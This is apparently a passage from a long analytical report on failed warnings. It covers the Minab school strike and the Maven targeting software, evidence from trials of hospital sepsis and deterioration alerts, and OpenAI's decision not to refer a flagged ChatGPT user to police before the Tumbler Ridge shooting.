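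That second remark matters more for safety, because a contract can settle who is to blame for a bad record but does not show a targeting officer whether anyone has checked it. Several former senior officers now work for Palantir, some of them with high-level clearances at Central Command's headquarters in Tampa, where they keep the software running. It is unclear from the published accounts whether any of them knew what the staff expected of Maven.

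After the strike, Palantir reportedly added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for reasons to disqualify it and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. One unnamed person told Bloomberg that these had already caught some anomalies, but did not say how many or how often they raised false alarms. The addition shows that the check the staff had imagined could be built. It does not prove that the earlier version was defective, because software can lack a function that nobody has asked for.

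A program that only compares the records already in Maven would have missed the error at Minab, because those records were old but consistently described a military site, and the analyst's note was in another system. To catch the error, the program would have needed that note, recent satellite images or public sources such as the school's website. The new functions also give staff more reason to believe that Maven checks its own data, so staff may pay less attention to errors that the functions miss.

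### The inquiries and the US position

Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the missiles were American, according to Bloomberg's sources, and by early March a preliminary review had found that the US was probably responsible. ARY News reported at the time that the Pentagon had "accepted responsibility", but it seems to have confused an internal finding with a public admission. Bloomberg later reported that the US had never publicly admitted responsibility.

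The ordinary audit then stopped partway. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays CNN's account. The first two stages of damage assessment, which determine whether a strike hit and damaged its intended target, took place within a week. In the third, which should have followed, analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the available intelligence to determine what happened and how it affected the wider operation. As of early July, nobody had ordered this third stage, which CNN's sources called unprecedented for such a notable strike.

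One source said the DIA could not do its review while an independent investigation was under way. Central Command had given that investigation to a general from outside the command, who submitted findings in April. An official blamed the further delay on the need to examine layers of mistakes going back years. Another source suggested a political reason. In 2025 a third-stage review had contradicted President Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities, the findings reached the press, and the DIA's director lost his job.

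Central Command restricted the investigators' interviews to a few officers while other commanders were still launching strikes on Iran. The Pentagon counted 13,000 targets hit in the first weeks of the war, according to 72news.ru. If many of those targets' records were as old as the one for Minab, officers needed the lessons during those weeks to correct their next target lists, but an audit that reached only a few people could not help them do that.

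By October the report had been nearly complete for months. Hegseth's advisers told Pentagon staff that they meant to hold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, though nobody had fixed a date, according to Bloomberg's sources in *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* (The Straits Times). Congress has tried to force disclosure. In June, senators added a clause to the annual defence bill that would limit Hegseth's travel money until his department releases certain information about its operations, according to *Senate eyes Hegseth travel cuts without probes into Iran school bombing* (Stassis, 2026). The House version would give its armed services committee the final report within 30 days of completion. The Pentagon can postpone that deadline by describing the investigation as unfinished, as it still did in October.

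A separate UN body, the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, published its conclusions in September. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, both at Minab and in a strike at Lamerd the same day that killed 22 people. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the mission's report is not binding, though it could support later proceedings in international courts. On Minab, the mission wrote that the US had not done everything feasible to verify the target and that this failure "went beyond negligence". It found no sign of military use of the school. According to Kayhan, it also judged that the US knew of a considerable risk of hitting a civilian site and acted recklessly. If CNN's account is right, it would support that judgement, because commanders who override a warning about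 old records know that some of the records may be wrong.

The US government rejects the charge. White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly replied that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Officials repeat that the US does not target civilians. That denial does not answer the mission, since an attack can be indiscriminate without anyone intending to kill civilians. Trump at first blamed Iran, but weapons analysts identified the fragments as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have. In June he told reporters, "Mistakes are made. War is nasty," according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*. In July he told Fox News he doubted anybody would ever be able to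 say what had happened.

### How far AI caused the error

Taking the reported failures one at a time gives a rough answer:

| Reported failure | Reported by | Likely without AI? |
|---|---|---|
| The target record kept its old military classification | Bloomberg, CNN | Yes |
| The analyst's note stayed in an unconnected system | Bloomberg, CNN | Yes |
| Analysts left fixed sites until last | CNN | Yes |
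| Commanders set aside warnings about old records | CNN | Probably, since the order for a massive first strike created the hurry |
| Nobody from the civilian-harm staff reviewed the site | Bloomberg | Yes |
| Staff had minutes instead of hours with the target list | Bloomberg | Probably not to this degree |
| Staff expected the software to catch stale information | Bloomberg | No |

Most of these are old problems of keeping records and managing people. The US made a similar mistake in May 1999, when it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. By the American account, which China did not accept, intelligence staff picked the wrong building while trying to locate a Yugoslav arms agency, and the databases meant to catch such errors did not have the embassy's current location. An intelligence officer had doubts about the target, but the strike went ahead.

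The two failures that involve AI both concern Maven. Bloomberg places Maven between the first intelligence inputs and the later reviews, so people still had a chance to catch the error afterwards. It is hard to judge how much these two failures contributed to the strike. The IRGC's navy was a priority, so officers working by hand would probably have listed the Minab site too, and there is no evidence that they spent the hours Maven now saves on checking records. Still, someone who has to read a file to decide whether a target serves the operation is more likely to notice something odd than someone who receives a finished list. Faster preparation also made it easier to assemble more than 1,000 targets at short notice. With a slower process, commanders would have had to shorten the list or start later, and either might have spared the school.

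The claim of overreliance needs some caution because it comes from unnamed officials of the organisation that made the mistake, who may prefer to blame software. The main denial comes from the company that sells the software. It would help to know how many people held this belief about Maven and whether any of them skipped a check because of it. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether Maven had been used to identify the school as a target, and the Pentagon has not published an answer.

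AI could also have prevented the strike. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told a congressional human rights commission that AI can help verify intelligence and find changes in images. A program that compared each fixed site with new satellite pictures would have had about nine years to detect the wall at Minab, with no deadline. Central Command instead used AI to save hours in the final days before the strike, working from records that nobody had checked.

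Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the same hearing, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". At Minab, the analyst in 2019 knew that the site had changed but apparently had no say over the target list. The commanders could have removed the school from the list, but by all accounts they had at most a general warning that the record was old. If anyone had asked, the remaining civilian-harm specialist at Central Command might have brought the analyst's knowledge to the commanders.

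## Hospital alerts for patients who are getting worse

At Minab, an analyst's note about the school stayed in a system that the people choosing targets did not read. Similarly, hospital nurses record their worries about patients throughout the electronic record, but other staff rarely look at these comments, according to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*. On a paper chart, a nurse could at least circle a number in red or put a coloured sheet at the front.

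### From the bedside to intensive care

On an ordinary ward, a nurse measures each patient's pulse, breathing, blood pressure, temperature and oxygen level every few hours. English hospitals combine these measurements into a single score, the National Early Warning Score 2 (NEWS2). At a score of five, a ward doctor should normally see the patient urgently, and at seven, staff with intensive-care skills should carry out an emergency assessment. In many hospitals these staff form a rapid response team, which goes to any ward that calls it. The team can treat the patient on the ward or ask the intensive care unit (ICU) for a bed, and the ICU's doctors decide whether to give one.

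*A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* reports that a patient's measurements often worsen about 24 hours before death or a move to intensive care, and that staff sometimes overlook this. The NEWS2 early warning score ignores age, frailty and laboratory results, and produces many false alarms. Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015) point out in *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* that nurses often sense something is wrong without relying on the measurements. If worry alone is a valid reason to call the rapid response team, a nurse can get help without first persuading a ward doctor, who may be covering several wards at night.

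Predictive alerts are part of the detection step in this chain. Software reads the electronic record, recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes or every hour, and notifies someone when the score passes a threshold. A nurse must still examine the patient, a doctor must order treatment, and the ICU must have a bed. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, a Korean study, cites a Cochrane review that found no consistent benefit to patients from the older chain, which combined early warning scores with rapid response teams.

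### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis, in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its organs, is a good candidate for prediction because early treatment helps. Each hour of delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in mortality, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Epic Systems, which makes the electronic records software used by many US hospitals, released a sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

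Three years later, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. According to a summary by NHLBI, the US heart, lung and blood institute, the model missed 1,709 of these cases (67%), even though it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case.

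Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that the Michigan team measured an "area under the curve" of 0.63 for the model, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The area under the curve is the probability that the model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. One of the researchers said in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which are imprecise and do not reflect what matters to patients.

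The first version's inputs also included antibiotics. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so she learns little from an alert that follows her order. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, the model's accuracy was 87% in one evaluation, but only 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis and 53% on data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. These figures are probably areas under the curve, and if so, the last one is close to chance.

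Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. It uses a large set of decision trees instead of a fixed formula, learns from each hospital's patients, and defines sepsis clinically, as suspected infection together with organ dysfunction. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still had the first version. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report these numbers in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The new version's area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, about twice the share for the old version. Depending on the site, the median warning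 came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before doctors first acted on a suspicion of sepsis.

The improvement at Michigan is smaller than it looks from the 60% figure. In the first hour after a patient arrives, the new version's scores are unreliable unless a blood count is available, so Epic advises hospitals to disregard them. The researchers excluded patients who already had sepsis by the end of that hour, who made up 30% of Michigan's cases. If those patients are counted as misses, the new version caught about 42% of cases there, compared with 33% for the old version in the 2021 study. In both studies, about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis.

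In these figures, an alert on Monday counts as correct even if the patient doesn't develop sepsis until Friday. If an alert counted only when sepsis developed within 12 hours, staff would handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases also varied between hospitals, from 14 to 37 on a scale of 100, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get far too many alerts or far too few. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the new version saves lives.

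### TREWS and the three-hour comparison

The best-known evidence that sepsis alerts save lives comes from TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System developed at Johns Hopkins University. At one hospital, it replaced a simple rule that triggered a pop-up whenever a patient showed two signs of inflammation and one of organ dysfunction, according to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*. A clinician opens the TREWS alert and confirms or dismisses it, depending on whether they think the patient probably has sepsis.

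*Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis* (Adams, Henry and colleagues, 2022) followed about 590,000 patients at five hospitals and analysed 6,877 with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before anyone ordered antibiotics. After adjustment for severity and other factors, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did, a relative reduction of about 19%.

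Both groups had alerts, so the study compares fast confirmation with slow or no confirmation, not TREWS with a hospital that has no alerts. Clinicians also chose which alerts to confirm, and this alone can produce a difference in deaths. Suppose TREWS has no effect and flags 1,000 patients with sepsis. In 600 the infection is obvious, and 10% of them die. The other 400 have confusing symptoms, and 20% of them die. If clinicians promptly confirm 80% of the obvious cases and 30% of the confusing ones, 12% of the confirmed patients die and 17% of the rest, so the alert appears to save five patients in every hundred even though it has no effect.

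Adjusting for severity can't account for what the doctor saw at the bedside but the record leaves out. A busy night is another possible cause, because a doctor with no time to confirm an alert may also have less time for the patient. The bias could also run the other way if doctors confirm the sickest patients' alerts first. A companion study by Henry and colleagues found that patients whose alerts were promptly confirmed got their first antibiotic order 1.85 hours sooner. At 4% per hour, that would reduce deaths by about 7%, well short of 19%. The 4% is an observational estimate, and prompt confirmation may have led to other treatment too, but the gap is a reason to suspect that the two groups differed in more than timing.

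A Korean study, *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, has the same weakness. The software flagged 2,906 ward patients. About 15 of those whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours had a cardiac arrest (1.06%), compared with about 31 of the rest (2.07%). Staff may not have had time to reassess a patient whose heart stopped an hour after the alert. Unless the researchers corrected for this, such patients raise the second group's rate even if reassessment does no good.

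Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, used a better method to evaluate an alert that was already in use. They compared patients whose scores were just above the alert threshold with patients just below it, who should be almost identical except for the alert. The combined rate of emergency calls, ICU transfers and cardiac arrests was about ten percentage points lower just above the threshold, but deaths did not fall. Hakimzada, a hospital doctor, notes in a commentary that the study tested the alert together with a new routine in which the nurse and the doctor discussed the patient, so it can't separate their effects.

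### What randomised trials found

The 2025 trial of CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses) randomly assigned wards to use the software, so the staff's reactions could not determine which group a patient was in. CONCERN uses nurses' comments and checks that others overlook. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* describes how it tracks when and how often nurses assess a patient, then turns the pattern into an hourly risk score for the whole team. A nurse who keeps returning to the same bed at night is probably worried, even if the patient's blood pressure is normal.

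The trial ran for a year on 74 hospital units in two health systems. It covered 60,893 hospital stays, about half of them with the CONCERN score, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tool captures all-cause deteriorations, lowers risk of death by 35%*. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% with CONCERN and 0.95% without it, or one death avoided for every 250 patients, according to NEJM Journal Watch. Stays were 11.2% shorter with CONCERN, and the risk of sepsis was 7.5% lower.

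The risk of an unplanned ICU transfer, however, rose by 24.9%. CU Anschutz's *Nurses Power AI Model to Improve Care of Hospitalized Patients* attributes this to timely escalation. The protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, had listed fewer unplanned transfers among the aims, so the team reinterpreted the result afterwards. Their explanation is plausible because fewer patients died. But transfers are evidently a poor measure of success, since Gallo and colleagues counted a fall in transfers as a benefit. The protocol did not list time to treatment as an outcome, so the trial provides little evidence of how much sooner patients were treated because of the score.

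The size of CONCERN's effect is less certain than its direction. The raw death rates differ by 42%, while the reported reduction in risk is 35.6%, perhaps because patients in the wards with the score were already somewhat healthier. Albers, one of the researchers, spoke of a 12% increase in the number of people who left hospital alive. This probably means that patients went home sooner, since about 99% of patients survived in both groups and the number of survivors couldn't have risen by 12%.

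Another large trial, *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024), covered 15,965 patients and 39 physicians. Software read the electrical trace of each patient's heart and warned the physician if the risk of death was high. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% in the control group. Here too, the group with fewer deaths made more use of scarce beds, because its high-risk patients received more intensive care.

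In a Thai trial, 68% of emergency department sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% under standard care, according to *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*. Only three of the 11 studies in that review measured what happened to patients after the alert. The others tested only the software's predictions.

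Hospital alerts may not need AI. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with about 60,000 patients in Saudi Arabia. Deaths in hospital within 90 days were about 15% lower with an alert that used a simple rule based on blood pressure, breathing rate and alertness.

The clearest negative results are older and come from Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St Louis. In the first trial, *A trial of a real-time Alert for clinical deterioration in Patients*, eight wards alternated between receiving and not receiving alerts, which the software texted to the ward's nurse manager. Flagged patients were much more likely to die than other patients, but they did no better on wards that received the messages. The second trial, *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts*, sent the alerts to the rapid response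 team instead. ICU transfer rates were 17.8% with alerts and 18.2% without, and mortality hardly differed. With 571 patients, this trial was too small to rule out a worthwhile benefit. Its result is consistent with any effect from lowering the odds of a transfer by about a third to raising them by half.

A good score may also reduce emergencies without reducing deaths, as a bedside score for children did in the large EPOCH trial. *Early prediction of unplanned critical care transfers in children* summarises the trial.

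| Study | How patients were compared | Who received the alert | Result with the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONCERN | Wards chosen at random | The whole care team | Deaths 0.55% instead of 0.95%, more ICU transfers |
| Heart-trace trial | At random | The patient's physician | Deaths 3.6% instead of 4.3% |
| Barnes-Jewish, first trial | Wards alternated | The nurse manager | No difference |
| Barnes-Jewish, second trial | At random | The rapid response team | No clear difference in transfers or deaths |
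| Gallo and colleagues | Just above or below the threshold | Nurse and doctor, with a joint routine | Fewer emergencies, no fewer deaths |

*Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan for a Korean trial that introduces an alert at different times in random order. The paper's first-listed affiliation is VUNO, a medical AI company.

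### Who can act on an alert

The first Barnes-Jewish trial is the clearest case of a warning that reached someone with little power to act. Its alerts went to nurse managers, who could send a nurse to the bedside but needed someone else to order antibiotics or an ICU bed. The physicians in the heart-trace trial could order treatment themselves. CONCERN showed nurses and doctors the same score, which may have helped a nurse convince a doctor that her worry was justified.

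The second Barnes-Jewish trial suggests that sending alerts to people who can act is not enough. RWJBarnabas Health, a New Jersey hospital group, also sends alerts straight to its rapid response teams, with more encouraging results. *RWJBarnabas Health AI system cuts patient deaths by 18%*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes how Epic's Deterioration Index, a general risk score, alerts the teams at 11 hospitals. The death rate among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the system was introduced, according to Callahan (2026). But this was a before-and-after comparison, and other changes in care during those years could explain part of the fall. Adjusting for patients' risk reduced the fall in the odds of death from 24% to 18%, so some of the apparent gain came from differences between the patients.

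How often staff respond to alerts varies widely. At one major health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts in 2023. In the Korean cardiac arrest study, where reviewing treatment after an alert was optional, staff reassessed or treated 48% of flagged patients within a day. Henry and colleagues reported that clinicians evaluated 89% of TREWS alerts and confirmed 38% of those. The three rates measure different actions, so they can't be used to rank the products, but they show that an alert can have no effect in most cases because nobody responds to it. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* attributes much of the difference between Epic's model and TREWS to nurses and doctors having helped design TREWS, though it acknowledges that the two also differ in data, definitions and support.

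The 13% is the starkest measurement of alert fatigue, the habit of ignoring alerts after too many false ones. Michigan's figures for the new Epic model illustrate how the habit forms. The threshold that caught 60% of the measured cases would flag about 51 patients a day, of whom about seven would have sepsis. If 30 wards shared them equally, each ward would get fewer than two flagged patients a day and see a real case about every four or five days. That is little work, but a nurse on such a ward would learn that the alert is usually wrong. Repeated alerts for the same patient make the fatigue worse. Wong and colleagues calculated in 2026 that suppressing repeats for eight hours considerably reduces the number of alerts. However, the remaining alerts are no more likely to be right.

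Better models reduce false alerts somewhat, but most of their alerts are still false. A review cited in *MultiCardioNet* found that staff had to check 4.9 patients for each real case with statistical models, compared with 7.1 with older scores.

Some hospitals therefore have a team away from the ward sort the alerts first. At Kaiser Permanente, a health system in northern California, specially trained nurses read each flagged patient's record. If the danger seems real, they telephone the hospital's rapid response nurse, who examines the patient and contacts the doctor. The remote nurses then follow the patient's progress, so they can notice if nobody acts on the alert. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar and colleagues, 2020) compared flagged patients at 19 Kaiser hospitals before and after each joined the programme. Within 30 days,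 15.8% died with the programme and 20.4% without it, a reduction of 16% after adjustment. Kaiser did not assign hospitals at random, but they joined at different times, so a general improvement over time is a less likely explanation than at RWJBarnabas.

A remote team adds another approval step where alerts can queue. Suppose one nurse on duty around the clock handled Michigan's 51 flagged patients a day and needed 15 minutes for each. The average alert would take about 32 minutes, including waiting and review, according to a simple queueing formula. That would take up a small part of a seven-hour warning but more than a third of a 1.4-hour warning. In return, ward staff would see far fewer false alarms, and the nurse would see enough real cases to get better at recognising them.

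A hospital that adds a remote team or a more accurate score still has the same number of intensive care beds. Suppose a fifth of an ICU's admissions are unplanned transfers from wards. A 25% rise in those transfers, as in the CONCERN trial, would increase total admissions by 5%, which can sharply lengthen the wait for a bed in a unit that is nearly full. Liu, a clinician who wrote an enthusiastic review of the trial, advised hospitals to expand their ICUs before adopting the score.

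## A flagged ChatGPT account and the decision not to call the police

A hospital alert goes to colleagues who can walk to the patient's bed. A software company that suspects a user is planning to kill people can close the account, but it has to escalate the case to the police to have someone visit the user or remove a gun from the house. In June 2025, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, considered alerting the police about a user in Canada but decided against it, and eight months later she killed eight people.

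### From the flag to the killings

OpenAI's vice-president of global policy confirmed the main steps in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). After an automated system detected the account, human reviewers considered whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning". According to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*, the company had flagged the account for "furtherance of violent activities" and considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national force that also polices many small towns.

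On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a town of 2,700 people in British Columbia. She killed a teaching assistant and five pupils at her former school, and then herself. At least 25 other people were injured. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* quotes an RCMP spokesman confirming that OpenAI contacted the force after the shootings.

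The public account of the internal debate comes from anonymous sources who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. According to a summary of the story in the Indian newspaper Financial Express, Van Rootselaar had described scenes of gun violence over several days, and about a dozen employees examined the messages. Some saw a possible real threat and wanted to inform the Canadian authorities, while others doubted that the case met the legal and internal standards for doing so. The company's leaders then chose not to report it. OpenAI has confirmed that it considered a referral, but O'Leary's letter does not mention any disagreement.

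British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a federal court in San Francisco on 21 September 2026, after more than 30 victims' families and survivors had brought their own cases. The province alleges that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that the leadership did not act, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). Its complaint cites whistleblowers and the Wall Street Journal's reporting, so it is only partly independent of the newspaper's account. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes a more specific allegation that the global affairs team, under the political strategist Chris Lehane, overruled the recommendations. OpenAI denies this.

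The right remedy depends on which version is true. If staff applied the threshold honestly and the case fell short, a lower threshold would fix the problem. If executives refused a referral to protect the company's image, they could do so again under any threshold, so OpenAI would have to change who holds the formal authority to decide. The chat logs may help show how specific the June messages were. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* reports that a US judge ordered them unsealed on 8 December 2026. The logs cannot show who overruled whom, which would take internal emails or testimony.

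### One threshold for a ban and a higher one for the police

OpenAI could ban a user for any violation of its usage policy, but it required "a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others" before calling the police. It could therefore consider a user too dangerous to serve but not dangerous enough to report, as it did with Van Rootselaar. The software had detected the account and people had read the messages, but the company decided not to call the police, so they learned nothing from the detection or the review.

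Whether a threat is credible depends partly on facts outside the conversation, such as whether the user can get a gun. The police can check these facts more easily than a company that sees only the chat, but under this rule they heard about a case only after the company had judged the threat credible without their help. US banks, by contrast, report payments on suspicion alone.

The requirement that harm be imminent excludes people whose plans are still vague, and in June 2025 Van Rootselaar may not have had a plan at all. It also means that the police learn of a case when they have the least time to act. But "imminent" can be read more broadly. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada allowed a breach of lawyer-client confidentiality when the public faced a clear, serious and imminent danger, but held that a threat could be urgent even if the person meant to carry it out some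 time in the future. Under that reading, OpenAI's threshold might have covered a user who described shootings without naming a day.

The ban did little to protect anyone outside ChatGPT. It stopped OpenAI from serving that account, but it also meant the company could no longer see what the user wrote there. O'Leary disclosed that Van Rootselaar had a second account, which OpenAI found only after her name became public. The company's system for recognising banned users who return had not detected her.

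### What the police could have done

Police had visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental-health concerns and had once temporarily removed firearms, according to Financial Express. OpenAI had the violent messages but, as far as anyone has reported, did not know about these visits. Before the attack on Pearl Harbor, the Army and the Navy similarly each had information the other lacked.

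With both the chat and the record of earlier visits, the RCMP could have interviewed her or sought a mental-health assessment. Canadian law also lets police ask a judge for permission to seize weapons from someone who is a danger to others, even if that person has committed no crime. An officer who knew about the earlier visits would probably have taken the messages more seriously than a reviewer in San Francisco who had only the chat.

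It is much less certain that a referral would have prevented the attack. The police had already visited repeatedly and had once taken guns away, and the killings still happened. A visit in June could have ended with a talk at the front door and a note in a file, and its effect might not have lasted the eight months until the attack. Nobody can say what the police would have done with a referral, but they would have had time to act on it. Even if the report had waited in a police queue for a month, seven months would have remained, so delay played almost no part in this case.

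### Missed warnings and mistaken referrals

OpenAI defends a high threshold for calling the police by citing users' privacy and the distress that police contact can cause when there is no strong evidence of a threat. People write to chatbots about their anger, their nightmares and the plots of their novels, and a police visit could frighten someone who was never going to hurt anybody. Some people who need help might stop confiding in anyone. Very few of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users are killers, so most automated flags will be false, just as most fraud alerts are false because fraud is rare.

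Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, expects more wrongful flags as OpenAI tightens its rules. In CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026), he recalls that automatic reporting of child abuse images caught parents who had photographed their child in the bath, and that innocent people struggled to get off no-fly lists. He doesn't rule out companies monitoring conversations, but he thinks society, not private companies, should set the rules, including how much privacy users can expect.

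However, the two errors do very unequal harm. An unnecessary police visit is unpleasant, while a missed attack can kill many people. This supports a lower threshold, but it doesn't determine how low. Many people would accept 999 unnecessary visits to prevent one killing, but they might not accept a million. Choosing a threshold sensibly requires a rough estimate of how many harmless users would be referred to the police at each level, and the figures published so far don't provide one.

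OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). That is a little over two a day worldwide, which police forces could easily handle. But the company did not say which countries received them, how many led to arrests, or how the total compares with earlier quarters. The total alone doesn't show how many referrals prevented attacks and how many involved harmless users, such as novelists.

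In one of the two cases OpenAI cited as evidence that referrals help, police in Brazil accused a 36-year-old farmer of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI informed the FBI, which passed the case to Brazil's justice ministry. The farmer spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His detention must have begun around 20 June, so he is not one of the 200. He may have been about to commit a murder. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If the lawyer is right, everyone who handled the case after OpenAI relied on half a conversation, and could have been misled in the same way.

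Child-safety reports are far more common. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 of them for the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day, though several can concern the same user. They go to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American clearing house that, according to an earlier OpenAI report on child safety, reviews them and sends them on to the police. No equivalent body sorts threats of violence. Threats would also be harder to sort, because an abuse image is itself evidence of a crime and a violent story usually isn't.

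| | What triggers a report | Who receives it first | Does US law generally require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious bank payment | Suspicion of a crime such as money laundering | The Treasury's financial-crime bureau | Yes |
| Child abuse image | The image | NCMEC | Yes |
| Threat of violence in ChatGPT | A risk that OpenAI judges imminent and credible | Police or the FBI | No |

### What OpenAI changed

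O'Leary wrote on 26 February 2026 that OpenAI had already loosened its criteria for referring accounts to the police. Staff now recognise that a user may be dangerous even without having discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental-health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, she wrote, the company would refer the account it banned in June 2025.

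That claim is hard to test, since the people making it already knew about the attack. O'Leary dated the work on the criteria to "several months ago", which probably means before the attack. If so, OpenAI had a rule that would have sent this case to the police in time, but it had closed the case under the old rule and apparently did not reopen it. Global News reported in *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* that it asked when the change took effect and got no answer.

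An audit of old decisions after the change might have caught the case. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that Solomon later asked for one, telling Altman in March to reassess whether each message flagged in the past year should be referred to the RCMP. A published count from such a review would be useful because it would show how many more people would be referred to the police under the looser criteria.

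OpenAI also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds in its automated systems. Direct contacts would remove intermediate steps like those in the Brazilian case, but they would speed up a referral only after the company had decided to make it. BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure* says Solomon was not satisfied and had yet to see a detailed plan. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reports that Altman apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police.

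OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published a few days later, describes the current chain. Automated systems flag an account, and trained reviewers dismiss the case, act on it or escalate it. A smaller number of cases get a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria, and OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. The old threshold also required an imminent and credible risk, but OpenAI has changed how much evidence it needs to meet it. Users can appeal a ban, but a referral is harder to undo because the police already have the information.

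Outsiders have some access to this process. Solomon announced in April that Canada's AI safety institute could see all of OpenAI's protocols and was writing a report, according to meadowlakeNOW's *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). OpenAI has promised a public safety report every six months from early 2027, but Rijo notes that it has not committed to particular figures. An auditor who wanted to know how staff apply the protocols would also have to read a sample of the cases they chose not to refer.

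### Proposals for a duty to report

In March 2026 British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said OpenAI would join the province in pressing for a national legal standard on reporting dangerous conversations. In September the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code so that AI companies could be held accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026). Her party has since lost power, and in CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’* (2026) she urges the incoming Conservative government to continue the lawsuit and the campaign for a new law.

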